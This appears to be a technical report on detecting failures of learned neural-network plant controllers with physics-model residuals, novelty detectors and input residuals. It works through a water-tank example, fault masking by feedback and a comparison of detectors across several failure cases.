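# Using physics-model residuals to detect the failure of learned controllers

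## Learned controllers, plant models and two kinds of alarm

In control engineering, a residual is the difference between a measurement and the value a mathematical model predicts. While the model is good and nothing has broken, the residual stays near zero. When a valve sticks or a gauge drifts, the residual moves away from zero, sometimes well before anyone would notice a problem in the raw readings. Engineers have studied and used residuals to find faults in aircraft, engines and chemical plants since the 1970s. Residuals have a new use in monitoring learned controllers, whose rules come from data, because these controllers can go wrong without any outward sign.

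A *plant* is the physical system under control, such as a tank, a cooling loop or a power network. A controller reads the plant's sensors, computes commands for its pumps, valves or fans, and sends them, repeating this cycle as often as every second or every few minutes. Traditionally, an engineer wrote the rule for computing the commands. In a learned controller, the rule comes from recorded data or simulation and is usually a neural network.

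### What a learned controller does

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program uses many tried or recorded actions to adjust its rule for choosing actions and raise a numerical reward. The learned rule is called a policy. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) defines a policy as a function from states to actions, in that case from current conditions in a data centre to an airflow setpoint.

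One such policy has run the cooling of a working data centre. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes server rooms cooled by units that chill the air with cold water. The controller sets each unit's fan speed and valve opening. In a room with 11 units, the network computes 22 commands from about 80 measured quantities, with fresh data every two to five minutes. The paper reports 2,000 hours (about twelve weeks) of experiments in the production building, with savings of 14 to 21% of cooling energy and no breach of a safety or operating limit. These are the developers' own figures. They ran the full comparison with rival methods on a small testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit, because violations are unacceptable at a commercial site. The production experiments therefore probably provide little evidence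 about how the controller behaves when conditions turn bad.

Learned controllers are still rarely tried in real buildings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier survey by Wang and Hong, in which only 11% of the reinforcement-learning studies had reached a real building. It also describes a real-building trial in which a learned controller improved indoor temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller during a two-month cooling season, without using more energy. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a learned heat-pump controller in an occupied house for a month and estimated a saving of 20.9% (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%). The difficulties they list include mismatches between the modelled and true states and actions.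 In water treatment, Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* describes a learned system that adjusts chemical dosing through the day, and estimates that it could cut chemical use by 13% and the water wasted in cleaning the filters by 15%.

The problem with all such controllers is that they return a command even when the input is out of distribution, meaning outside the range or pattern of the training data. A neural network is a fixed chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, so it can compute a command from any list of numbers of the right length. It uses the same arithmetic whether or not the list resembles the training data, and returns a command just as quickly.

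The command will also usually look reasonable, because designers confine the output to the permitted range. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for chilled-water valves in hotels. So far it has run only in shadow mode, on 104 units, where the system logs the controller's advice but never executes it. The controller's last stage keeps every command between 0 and 100% open, and a separate fixed rule limits valve movement to 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle. Such limits protect the valve and the building from violent swings, but a wrong command of 60% can still satisfy them.

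A proportional-integral controller, which sets a valve from the present temperature error and the running sum of past errors, also returns a command for any input. But its rule has only two parameters, so an engineer who knows how it responds to a small error can predict how it will respond to a large one, until the valve is fully open or shut. Engineers have no such guarantee about how a network will respond to inputs outside its training data.

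Those data tend to be narrow. Zhan and colleagues point out that the historical records of data-centre cooling cover few conditions, because conventional controllers generated them. They add that reinforcement learning from a fixed record can assign falsely optimistic values to actions outside it, so training may steer the policy towards the actions the record covers least. Adding safety terms to the training does not fully solve this problem. Islam, Yao and colleagues note in *Neuro Symbolic Pump Scheduling* that learned pump controllers for water networks can still violate limits at deployment, such as minimum and maximum tank levels, even though their designers considered safety in training.

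### The plant residual

One way to watch such a system is to check the plant against physics. A plant model is a set of equations from physics that predicts the plant's measurements from its commands and its measured disturbances, a disturbance being an influence that the controller does not set, such as outdoor temperature or water demand. The plant residual is the measured output minus the output that the plant model predicts for the commands actually sent:

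$$r(t) = y(t) - \hat{y}(t)$$

Nyberg and Frisk (2020), in *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes*, pass this difference through a filter to reduce measurement noise, and give a small example that shows why the subtraction helps. Written as a differential equation, their plant obeys $\dot{y} = -2y + u + f$, where $u$ is the command and $f$ is a fault in the actuator, the device that carries the command out. The model knows nothing of the fault, so it computes $\dot{\hat{y}} = -2\hat{y} + u$. Subtract the second equation from the first and the residual, before filtering, obeys

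$$\dot{r} = -2r + f.$$

The command cancels out of the residual. In the simulation, a fault starts at 7 seconds, grows until 12 seconds and then disappears. Plots of the input and output with and without the fault are so similar that a person would struggle to pick out the faulty run, but the residual is zero in the healthy run and clearly nonzero in the faulty one. The drawback of this cancellation is that a residual near zero is evidence about the plant and its sensors, but not about whether the command was a good one.

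The phrase "commands actually sent" matters in that definition because, in the hotel system, the rate limit may change what the network proposed. If the plant model then received the original proposal, it would produce a residual even with nothing wrong in the plant. Ali and colleagues therefore store the executed command when they record the valve's effect.

No model matches its plant exactly. The difference between the healthy plant and its model, called model error, appears in the residual alongside any fault. Nyberg and Frisk say model accuracy is usually the main limit on this kind of diagnosis, and is more critical here than in control because the diagnosis runs in open loop. A controller with a rough model can correct its mistakes from the next measurement, whereas a bare simulation cannot. An observer adds this correction by using measurements to keep correcting a copy of the model.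 The operating conditions in which engineers have checked a plant model against measurements are its calibrated range. Outside that range, a large residual may come from model error rather than a fault in the plant.

### How analytical redundancy arose

Before engineers checked sensor readings against equations, they mostly checked them against fixed limits or other sensors. A limit check raises an alarm when a reading leaves its normal range. Duplicate sensors catch subtler faults, but if two gauges disagree, engineers know only that one is wrong, not which one. A system that has to keep working therefore needs three gauges and a way to take a majority vote among them.

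Analytical redundancy replaces some of the duplicates with known physical relations. Nyberg and Frisk place the first research reports on model-based diagnosis in the early 1970s, when on-line computing had become available, with chemical plants and aerospace among the earliest applications. In *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification*, Deckert, Desai and colleagues (1978) describe a NASA project on the F-8, an experimental aircraft with digital fly-by-wire control, in which a computer stands between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. They observed that the third sensor of each type did little except vote, but still added purchase and maintenance costs. To avoid that expense, their design kept two sensors of each type and took the third vote from the relations between different types of sensor. For example, a rate gyro measures how fast the aircraft turns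 and an attitude gyro measures its angle, so the accumulated output of the rate gyro should match the change in the attitude gyro's output.

A moving average of the difference between the twin sensors first detected that something had failed. The computer then ran a statistical test on each available physical relation, adding up the evidence sample by sample until it was strong enough to decide whether a given twin was faulty. Deckert and colleagues also ran the physical tests at regular intervals when the twins agreed, because two similar sensors in the same part of the aircraft can warm up and drift together, and comparing them would not reveal the error. They tested the scheme on a flight simulator and on telemetry from a real flight, to which they had added artificial failures. This evidence was good for its time but did not include sensors that had failed on their own in flight.

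Chow and Willsky, in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, later divided the task into generating the residual and deciding what to do about it, and argued that robustness could come from the first stage. Nyberg and Frisk give a general condition for analytical redundancy, which is that the observations $z$ determine some variable $x$ in at least two different ways, $x = f_1(z)$ and $x = f_2(z)$, where the two formulas agree only because of how the plant works and not as a matter of algebra. They hold that models can never replace duplicate hardware in the inner control loop of an aircraft, where the system has to detect a bad sensor and switch to another at once.

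### Novelty detectors and the case in between

A novelty detector compares current data with a record of normal data, without using a physics model, and raises an alarm when the two look different. It may simply check whether each measurement lies between its highest and lowest recorded values, or it may use the distance to the nearest recorded examples or the error of a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal readings. For a learned controller, the obvious record is its own training data, and an alarm then means that the controller is working out of distribution. Nothing has necessarily broken, and the command may still be good, because networks often cope with inputs somewhat beyond their training.

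The plant residual compares the plant's measurements with a physics model's predictions, and the novelty detector compares new data with past data. A learned-model residual is calculated like a plant residual, by subtracting the predicted measurement from the actual one. But like a novelty detector, it relies on past data, because the prediction comes from a model of the plant's dynamics fitted to that data.

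In the hotel system, a small network with about 14,000 parameters for each group of equipment forecasts every unit's temperature five minutes ahead. With each new forecast, the system also reports the error of the last one as a trust signal. In eighteen months of data from one hotel, Ali and colleagues measured average errors of 0.37 °C for air-handling units, 0.39 °C for fresh-air units and 0.11 °C for fan-coil units, so an error of several degrees would stand out. The network also takes one training step in every cycle. This keeps it up to date as the seasons change, but it would presumably also learn a sensor's slow drift, so the trust signal would stay small.

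A subtler weakness is that a model can fit its data well and still be wrong about what a command does. The first simulator that the same team built, and later retired, had this problem. It predicted the effect of a valve setting by looking up the seven most similar moments in the building's log. Hot rooms and open valves occur together in such a log because the existing controller opens the valve when a room is hot. For some units, the simulator reproduced that correlation instead of the cooling that an open valve causes. For most units, the valve had no effect in the simulator.

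Learned models also tend to degrade when they run on their own output. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, fitted several such models to sensor data from a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley and let each predict from its own previous prediction. The neural networks, trained to predict one step ahead, tended to collapse after about 50 to 100 steps. Models that only reused recorded transitions lasted longer. A one-step residual avoids this problem, unlike a long forecast, because each prediction starts from a new measurement.

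### The tank

The rest of this report uses a water tank as its example. A pump fills the tank and customers draw water from it. A learned controller reads the water level and the demand once a minute, then sets the pump's speed.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Area of the tank | 50 m² |
| Time between samples | 60 s |
| Pump command $u$ | 0 (off) to 1 (full speed) |
| Pump flow at full speed | 0.1 m³/s |
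| Demand $d$ | metered, in m³/s |
| Noise of the level gauge (standard deviation) | 2 mm |
| Normal level | 3 m |
| Lower limit | 0.5 m |
| Demand covered in training | up to 0.08 m³/s |

The plant model is a mass balance. In one sample the tank gains 60 seconds of pump flow and loses 60 seconds of demand, and dividing that volume by the area gives the change in level. Since 60/50 = 1.2,

$$h(k+1) = h(k) + 1.2\,\bigl(0.1\,u(k) - d(k)\bigr),$$

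with $h$ in metres and $k$ counting the samples. The equation assumes that pump and demand hold steady for the minute and that flow is proportional to the command, which is only roughly true of real pumps and so a ready source of model error. At full speed with no demand the level rises by 12 cm a minute. To hold it steady the controller has to send $u = 10d$, which comes to 0.8 at the highest demand in training. Between the normal level and the lower limit the tank holds 125 cubic metres.

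Write $y$ for the gauge reading. The residual is then

$$r(k+1) = y(k+1) - \bigl[\,y(k) + 1.2\,(0.1\,u(k) - d(k))\,\bigr].$$

Suppose the gauge shows 3.000 m, the demand is 0.06 and the command is 0.5. The model predicts a fall of 12 mm, to 2.988 m. If the next reading is 2.990 m, the residual is +2 mm, which is just noise. The current gauge reading gives one value for the level, and the reading a minute earlier plus the flows gives another, which is analytical redundancy in Nyberg and Frisk's sense.

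Each residual contains the errors of two readings. If those errors are independent, the residual's standard deviation in a healthy tank with a perfect model is 2 × √2, or about 2.8 mm. Over 50 square metres in one minute, that corresponds to a flow of about 2.4 litres per second, compared with the pump's 100. Consecutive residuals share a reading, so one high reading pushes one residual up and the next one down.

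The simplest novelty detector for this tank raises an alarm whenever metered demand exceeds 0.08. For a learned-model residual, an analyst would keep the form of the mass balance but fit its coefficients to a log, as $h(k+1) - h(k) = a\,u(k) - b\,d(k)$. The true values are $a = 0.12$ and $b = 1.2$. But if the old controller always matched the pump to the demand, then $u = 10d$ throughout the log, the level hardly moves, and $a = b = 0$ fits just as well. In the fitted model, the pump would then have no effect on the water level, like the valves in the hotel simulator. Real logs contain some imbalance between pump and demand, so the fit would seldom be that bad. The mass balance needs no log, because both coefficients come from the area of the tank and the rating of the pump.

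## Which failures leave a trace in the plant residual

In Nyberg and Frisk's small example, the command dropped out of the residual because the plant and the model both received it. The command cancels in the same way for every linear plant, whatever the controller, so we can work out which failures a plant residual can reveal with a few lines of algebra.

Write the plant as

$$y = Gu + f.$$

Here $u$ is the whole history of commands and $y$ is the whole history of measurements. $G$ is the plant model's transfer function, which maps commands to predicted measurements. $f$ is everything in the measurements that the model does not explain, whether it comes from a fault, an unmeasured disturbance or sensor noise.

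The obvious residual is $y - Gu$, which equals $f$, but it is nearly useless for a tank. A tank accumulates flow, so $G$ adds up every command since the start, and any error in the model adds up too. Even with nothing broken, a pump that ran at half speed and delivered 1% more than its rating would make $y - Gu$ drift by 0.6 mm a minute, or almost 90 cm a day.

The standard remedy is to factor $G$. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, write

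$$G = M^{-1}N,$$

where $M$ and $N$ are both stable, meaning that a bounded input always produces a bounded output. They then compute the residual as $r = My - Nu$. Substitute the plant's equation for $y$ and the command cancels:

$$r = M(M^{-1}Nu + f) - Nu = Nu + Mf - Nu = Mf.$$

For the tank, $M$ subtracts the previous reading from the present one, and $N$ multiplies the previous command by 0.12. The metered demand is another known input, with a factor of −1.2, and cancels in the same way. The result is the mass-balance residual from the earlier example. The 1% pump error contributes a steady 0.6 mm to each residual and no longer accumulates.

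The derivation does not depend on how the controller chose $u$. It may have used a formula, a neural network or a random choice, and it may have reacted to readings that the fault had already distorted. If the plant is healthy and the model is right, $f$ is zero and so is $r$, even when the command is disastrous.

Li and colleagues derive the result for loops with a linear controller and conclude that the residual "includes exclusively uncertain and faulty dynamics in the plant". The cancellation uses only the plant's equation, so it also holds for a neural network controller. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the black-box nature of neural networks makes it harder to guarantee anything about the loop they control. The residual can be used without such a guarantee but doesn't provide one, so a network could drain the tank while $r$ stays at zero.

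A better filter would not fix this. *Application of the unified control and detection framework* (2021) recalls a known result that, for a given plant model, all linear residual generators with fixed coefficients come from this same factorisation. Each is $My - Nu$ passed through a further filter $R$, so its output is $RMf$. $R$ can smooth the noise or emphasise one fault over another, but it can't recover the command, which has already cancelled.

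For the same reason, the residual doesn't have to change when the controller is retrained. In *A Setup for Active Fault Diagnosis*, Niemann (2006) presents this as an advantage of his design for detecting changes in a plant's parameters, since engineers can replace the feedback controller without changing the diagnosis part. Engineers commonly design the two parts separately, and Stoustrup, Grimble and Niemann (1997), in *Design of Integrated Systems for the Control and Detection of Actuator/Sensor Faults*, worked out when that is reasonable. Separate design is less reasonable when the model is wrong, because part of $Nu$ then remains after the subtraction and, as Lan and Patton point out, the controller affects fault detection.

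The residual is $Mf$, though, not $f$, so a lasting sensor error may barely show in it. Suppose the level gauge slips on its mount and then reads 50 mm too high. Because $M$ subtracts the previous reading, the residual is +50 mm once and then zero, although the gauge is still wrong. A detector that waits for several large residuals in a row would miss this fault. A gauge that drifts by 10 mm a day adds only about 0.007 mm to each residual, far less than the noise of 2.8 mm. The mass balance can check changes in level, but only the gauge measures the level itself.

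The unexplained part $f$ can also depend on the command. Li and colleagues distinguish additive faults, which are added to the output, from multiplicative faults, which scale with the plant's inputs and outputs and can make the loop unstable. A worn pump is a multiplicative fault because its shortfall grows with its speed, so it produces no residual when it is switched off. A command can't produce a residual in a healthy plant, but it does determine how large a residual such a fault produces.

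### The input residual

If the plant residual can't judge the command, a natural idea is to compute a residual for the command itself. Li and colleagues define an input residual as the command minus what a known control law would give,

$$r_u = u - F\hat{x},$$

where $\hat{x}$ is an observer's estimate of the plant's state and $F$ is the controller's gain. Both residuals come from the same observer, so the extra computation is small. In a loop with no outside reference signal, a linear controller that works as designed gives $r_u = 0$.

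Suppose an engineer had written the tank's rule as $u = 10d + 0.5(3 - y)$, which matches the demand and adds a correction for the level. With a demand of 0.06 and a reading of 2.9 m, the command should be 0.65. If the pump's electric drive records 0.60, the input residual is −0.05, and something has gone wrong between the rule and the pump.

A learned controller has no $F$, but engineers can run a second copy of the network on the recorded inputs and subtract its output from the command that reached the pump. The copy has to include everything that legitimately shapes the command, such as the rate limit in the hotel system and any internal state the network carries from one step to the next. The difference then becomes nonzero if a message gets lost, an operator overrides the controller, someone installs the wrong version of the weights, or a memory error corrupts a number.

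The residual stays at zero when the network makes a bad decision, because the copy of the network has the same weights and makes the same decision. The check can confirm that the pump received the network's command, but not that the command was sensible.

Replacing the copy with a different controller, such as the old written rule, doesn't solve this. The difference would then measure how far the learned controller departs from the old one, and operators install a learned controller because they want it to act differently. A network that has learned to fill the tank before the morning peak might correctly send 0.9 where the old rule would send 0.5. Judging the command requires looking at its consequences. A forecast check does this by running the plant model forward under the controller's commands.

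Classical work on failures deliberately excluded bad decisions. In *Intelligent Failure-Tolerant Control* (1990), Stengel distinguishes system failures, in which components break or misbehave, from system faults, which also include improper design. He covers only failures because "improper design is a separate issue". He adds that software does not fail as such, but it can contain programming faults that surface unexpectedly and are hard to detect.

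That division of labour made sense when an engineer wrote the control rule, because colleagues could review the design before start-up and afterwards only the hardware needed monitoring. A learned controller's design comes from training, and nobody has reviewed how it responds to most of the states it will encounter. The errors that Stengel set aside can therefore occur at any time during operation.

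### Five failures in the tank

Unless stated otherwise, each case below starts from a steady state with a demand of 0.05 cubic metres per second, a pump command of 0.5 and a level of 3 m. The figures exclude the noise, which has a standard deviation of 2.8 mm in each residual.

Suppose the pump loses 20% of its flow. It now delivers 0.04 cubic metres per second instead of the modelled 0.05, so the level falls by 12 mm in the next minute, while the model predicts no change. The residual is −12 mm, more than four standard deviations from zero. At pump speed $u$, the residual is $-24u$ mm.

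Real pumps usually lose flow slowly. *BALLAST* (2026) cites maintenance guidance that treats gradual wear as an expected operating condition, not a fault. It uses a residual of the same form, comparing the measured change in a tank's volume with the change expected from the nominal rates of its pumps and valves. Its wear experiments altered the forecasting model but not the simulated plant, so they did not test how the residual responds to a worn pump.

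The pump loss appears in the residual only because the model uses the command. If engineers put a flow meter on the pump's outlet and fed its reading to the model instead, the model would correctly predict the 12 mm fall and the residual would be zero. *Energy-Based Fault Detection and Isolation Framework for Flat Port-Hamiltonian Mechanical Systems* (2026) likewise uses the commanded effort for mechanical systems, because a measurement of the delivered effort already reflects the damage to the actuator.

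Now suppose the pump works but the tank leaks 0.01 cubic metres (10 litres) per second through an unmetered crack. The level again falls by 12 mm a minute and the residual is again −12 mm. A single residual can't show whether the missing water was never delivered or leaked out.

The flow meter would distinguish the two faults, reading 0.04 with a worn pump and 0.05 with a leak. Without one, engineers can change the command and compare residuals. The worn pump gives −19.2 mm at $u = 0.8$ and zero with the pump off, while the leak still gives −12 mm in both cases. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) shows how to compute small test inputs of this sort. In one of its simulations, with a feedback controller running, an input of limited energy was enough to identify the correct model after 400 time steps.

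Everyday operation may provide little of this variation. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) diagnoses faults by estimating from data how strongly each actuator affects the measurements and looking for changes. It could estimate the pumps' effects separately when their commands varied independently, but commands tied together by feedback remained a limitation. It also resolved many pump faults that a comparison method had left ambiguous, even though another neural network predicted the healthy sensor values more accurately. A model that predicts more accurately can therefore be less useful for diagnosis. In the tank, a controller that always sends $u = 10d$ at the normal level ties the pump to the demand, so the evidence that distinguishes a worn pump from a leak accumulates only when demand changes.

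Next, suppose the level gauge freezes at 3.000 m. The reading no longer changes, so the residual is the negative of the change the model predicts. While inflow equals demand, the model predicts no change and the residual is zero. If demand rises to 0.06 and the command stays at 0.5, the model predicts a fall of 12 mm, so the residual is +12 mm.

A good controller can hide a stuck gauge from the residual because it keeps inflow equal to demand. If the gauge sticks at exactly 3 m, the controller has no level error to correct and sends $u = 10d$ indefinitely. If the pump also delivers 2% less than its rating, a shortfall that wouldn't normally cause concern, the real level falls by 1.2 mm a minute and reaches the lower limit after about 35 hours. The residual stays at zero because the reading is constant and the model predicts a constant level. One simple defence is to check for missing noise.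 A healthy gauge with 2 mm of noise never repeats the same reading for an hour, so residuals of exactly zero are a warning.

The remaining two failures involve the controller's decisions. Suppose a water main bursts downstream of the meter and demand jumps to 0.12, well above the training data's maximum of 0.08. The network responds by stopping the pump. The level falls by 144 mm a minute and reaches the lower limit in about 17 minutes. The plant model receives $u = 0$ and $d = 0.12$ and predicts the same fall, so the residual stays at zero.

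The simple novelty detector on demand raises an alarm at the first reading. That alarm is valuable here because an operator who immediately runs the pump at full speed gains well over an hour. Even at a demand of 0.12, the level would then fall by 24 mm a minute and take about 104 minutes to reach the limit. But the detector would have raised the same alarm if the network had sensibly chosen full speed, because it monitors only the demand and not the command.

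In the last case, demand is 0.06 and the level is 3 m, a state that appears thousands of times in the training data. The right command is 0.6, but the network sends 0.3. Perhaps its reward weighted electricity savings too heavily, or training produced a rule that is good in general but wrong near this state. The level falls by 36 mm a minute, as the model predicts, so the residual is zero. Demand is in its normal range, so the novelty detector raises no alarm either. An ordinary low-level alarm set at 1 m would sound after about 56 minutes, only 14 minutes before the tank reached its lower limit.

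### Masking

The pump case left out the controller's response. As the level falls, the controller raises the command until the worn pump again delivers 0.05 cubic metres per second. This takes a command of 0.625, because the pump now delivers only 0.08 at full speed. The level stops falling, and once the controller has made up the lost water, an operator watching the level will find nothing wrong. This is called masking, where a controller corrects a fault's effect and the controlled quantity still looks normal.

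At $u = 0.625$ a healthy pump would raise the level by 15 mm a minute, but the real level does not rise, so the plant residual has grown from −12 to −15 mm. The table shows how it changes as demand rises.

| Demand (m³/s) | Command, healthy pump | Command, worn pump | Change in level, worn pump (per minute) | Plant residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0 | −15 mm |
| 0.064 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0 | −19.2 mm |
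| 0.08 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | −24 mm |
| 0.09 | 0.90 | 1.00 (saturated) | −12 mm | −24 mm |

The level looks normal up to a demand of 0.08. Beyond that, the pump saturates at full speed and the tank starts to empty. The fault had used up the pump's spare capacity long before then, while the level still looked normal.

A power-network example in *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) follows the same course. A fault-tolerant controller kept the voltage acceptable after the first loss of actuator capacity at 100 seconds. After another loss at 150 seconds, the voltage settled at a lower level. When the load changed at 200 seconds, the inverters, which feed power into the network, had too little capacity left, and the voltage fell below 90% of nominal.

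Masking also helps to separate the worn pump from the leak. The controller has to add only 0.01 cubic metres per second to make up for the leak, and it settles at a command of 0.6, where the residual is still −12 mm. With the worn pump, the residual moves from −12 to −15 mm as the command rises. This 3 mm difference is about the size of the noise in one residual, so detecting it takes several minutes of averaging.

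A larger command doesn't always make a fault easier to detect, though. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) points out that a detector's threshold may have to rise with the command, because uncertainty about the command's effect grows with its size. If the fault's effect grows more slowly than the threshold, a larger command hides the fault.

A novelty detector that monitors only demand and level can't find a masked fault, since both are normal. Adding the command helps, but how much depends on how the detector uses it. If it checks each quantity against its own recorded range, and the command never went above 0.8 in training, it raises an alarm only when demand passes 0.064. At a demand of 0.05, the command is 0.625, which is well inside the range.

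A detector that looks at the quantities together could do better, because in training a demand of 0.05 usually went with a command near 0.5. Whether a command of 0.625 stands out depends on how widely the commands varied around 0.5 at that demand. If the training log contains plenty of refilling at high speed, a command of 0.625 with that demand is ordinary. The unusual combination is a high command, a moderate demand and a level that does not rise. A detector sensitive to that combination has in effect learned the mass balance from data, and is close to a learned-model residual.

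*OperAItor* (2026), a system for running chemical processes through faults, provides some evidence from a monitor of this kind. The monitor uses principal component analysis, which summarises many correlated measurements by a few combinations of them, and its inputs include controller outputs. One of its two statistics measures how far the data have moved within the usual pattern. The other, the squared prediction error, measures how far the measurements depart from their usual relations to one another.

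When a pump that returns condensed liquid to a distillation column failed, the largest contributions came from the liquid held in the drum and the output of the top-temperature controller, so the controller's command helped reveal the fault. A biased pressure sensor, introduced at 15 minutes, at first raised mainly the squared prediction error. The other statistic responded strongly only at about 47 minutes, after the false reading had led the controller to disturb the process. In 14 of 20 benchmark scenarios, a simple diagnosis rule ranked a true fault first at the time of the first confirmed alarm. *OperAItor* cautions that its examples don't establish perfect detection across all the faults it covers.

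### Studies of masked and small faults

Feedback makes faults harder to find in the controlled output, because the controller is designed to remove deviations from it, but this is less true of a residual that also uses the command. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) repeats the common warning that feedback makes faults harder to find, then reports experiments on a physical laboratory helicopter under feedback control. Three faults affected the helicopter one after another. The observers' residuals revealed all three, and each detector responded to only one fault, so the alarms also showed which fault had occurred. However, the researchers knew which faults to look for when they designed the detectors.

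Sconyers, Lee and colleagues (2020) write in *Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops* that masking can delay detection, lead to loss of control, and waste fuel as the controller works against the fault. They built a hovercraft to test their methods, but their results come from simulation.

The most detailed recent study is *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*, a 2026 conference paper by Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues. They note that injecting test signals into a running loop is promising, but the disturbance may compromise safety. Instead, they monitor two quantities that any control loop already provides. The first is control effort, roughly the sum of the squared command over a time window. The second is tracking error, the gap between the target and the measured output over the same window. In a healthy loop, the two should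 rise and fall together. If the controller is masking a drift, it should need more effort for the same error.

They tested this in simulation, with a proportional-integral controller and a linear plant that tends to oscillate. The target changed at random every 50 milliseconds so that the loop never settled, since a settled loop would give only one point on the curve relating effort to error. To imitate a developing fault, they added a slowly growing drift to the measured output. By the end of a ten-second run, the drift had reached 10 units, more than five times the largest target value. The tracking error had barely changed, but the command had grown steadily.

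To detect the drift, they fitted a straight line to the error over 100 seconds of healthy operation and applied statistical tests to later deviations from that line. The line explained about 92% of the variation in the healthy error. With a drift that reached 1 unit, a test that accumulates small deviations raised an alarm at about 40 seconds, and another test responded at about 35 to 60 seconds. With a drift that reached 3 units, both responded promptly. As the drift grew, the line's intercept changed while its slope stayed about the same. They take this to mean that the loop could still track its target about as well but needed more control effort.

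The study clearly demonstrates masking and shows that the command can contain evidence of a fault when the output doesn't. It gives weaker support for a practical monitor, because the controller was not a learned one, the plant was a single linear system, and Baldo and colleagues leave nonlinear plants and industrial data to later work. The way they created the drift also complicates the result. If the drift represents a faulty sensor, then only the false reading tracks the target almost perfectly. The controller keeps that reading on target by pushing the real output away from it, and the growing control effort is a measure of that deviation.

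Their monitor also differs from a plant residual in two ways that would matter for the tank. First, it has no term for measured disturbances. They treat a temporary deviation as a disturbance and a persistent one as drift, so if demand stays high for a whole summer and makes a healthy pump work harder, the result could look like a fault. Second, the line describes the loop, including its controller, so retraining the network could move the line. They plan to study the effect of retuning the controller, which is unnecessary for the mass balance because the controller does not appear in it.

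Small faults are harder to detect. *Small fault detection from discrete-time closed-loop control using fault dynamics residuals* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) calls a fault small when the plant's states and commands stay close to their healthy values. A 2% pump loss in the tank would qualify. At half speed, it gives a residual of −1.2 mm, less than half the noise, and the controller compensates for the loss by raising the command from 0.5 to about 0.51.

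Adding up residuals can reveal some faults that are too small to see in a single residual. Consecutive residuals share a reading, so the errors of all but the first and last readings cancel in the sum. Over ten minutes the pump loss adds up to −12 mm, while the noise in the total is still only 2.8 mm. This works because the fault always pushes the residual in the same direction and the model is exact. A fault whose effect changes sign over the plant's cycle could cancel in a plain sum.

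Zhang and colleagues study unknown nonlinear plants, for which engineers have no exact equation to subtract. They train a model of the plant's behaviour that is accurate near conditions the plant has already been in, and raise an alarm when the absolute size of the changes caused by a fault exceeds an adaptive threshold. They prove a condition under which the method detects a fault, and report that this condition is much less demanding than those of earlier methods. A follow-up, *Small Fault Detection of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Uncertain Systems*, adds an upper bound on the time to detection and a benchmark with three connected tanks. Both papers test the method only in simulation, so it is still unclear how well it works with real pumps and imperfect meters.

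### Failures and detectors compared

The table shows how four detectors respond to the tank's failures and to two of the cases from earlier in the section. It assumes that the plant model is accurate and that the plant residual is computed from the command that reached the pump's drive. The joint novelty detector monitors demand, level and command together.

| Failure | Plant residual | Novelty detector on demand | Joint novelty detector | Input residual (copy of the network) |
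|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump loses 20% of its flow | −12 mm, then −15 mm after the controller's correction | No alarm | Alarm if the correction exceeds the usual scatter | Zero |
| Unmetered leak of 0.01 m³/s | −12 mm, before and after the correction | No alarm | As for the pump, but with a smaller correction | Zero |
| Level gauge freezes, inflow equals demand | Zero, with the noise missing | No alarm | No alarm | Zero |
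| Level gauge freezes, inflow differs from demand | Minus the predicted change in level | No alarm | Alarm if the imbalance is large enough | Zero |
| Level gauge jumps to a constant offset | One spike, then zero | No alarm | Brief alarm at most, if the controller restores the reading | Zero |
| Command altered on its way to the pump | Zero | No alarm | Alarm only if the altered command is unusual | Nonzero |
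| Demand of 0.12, controller stops the pump | Zero | Alarm | Alarm | Zero |
| Bad command in a familiar state | Zero | No alarm | Alarm only if the command is unusual for that state | Zero |

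## Building the residual and the forecast check

The plant residual compares the model's prediction with the latest reading, so it tests the plant and its sensors. A bad command in a familiar state leaves no residual, because the plant does what the model predicts. Running the same model forward under the controller's commands can still expose the bad command by predicting where it leads.

Nyberg and Frisk expect building the model to be most of the work of designing a diagnosis system. Once the model exists, building a residual takes four steps: list the equations and unknowns, count the redundant equations, choose a form for the residual, and check on healthy data that it stays near zero.

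### Counting the equations

The list should contain every equation that holds in the healthy plant, and every quantity in those equations that neither an instrument nor the command log supplies. The tank has four equations:

- the level's rate of change equals pump flow minus outflow, divided by the area;
- the pump flow equals 0.1 times the command;
- the outflow equals the reading of the demand meter;
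- the level equals the reading of the gauge.

The unknowns are the level, the pump flow and the outflow. The rate of change doesn't count separately, because it follows from the level. Three equations are enough to calculate three unknowns, so the fourth is redundant and can be used as a test. Without the demand meter there would be only three equations, with none left over to form a residual.

A flow meter on the pump's outlet adds a fifth equation but no unknown, so two equations are now redundant. The engineer can combine the equations in different ways to get three different residuals. The pattern of zero and nonzero residuals then narrows down the possible faults, an approach that Nyberg and Frisk call structured residuals.

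| Fault | Mass balance with commanded flow | Mass balance with metered flow | Metered minus commanded flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn pump | Nonzero | Zero | Nonzero |
| Leak from the tank | Nonzero | Nonzero | Zero |
| Faulty flow meter | Zero | Nonzero | Nonzero |
| Faulty level gauge | Nonzero | Nonzero | Zero |

The leak and the faulty gauge have the same pattern, so we can tell them apart only by how the residual changes over time. For example, a leak gives a steady residual, while a gauge that slips gives a spike.

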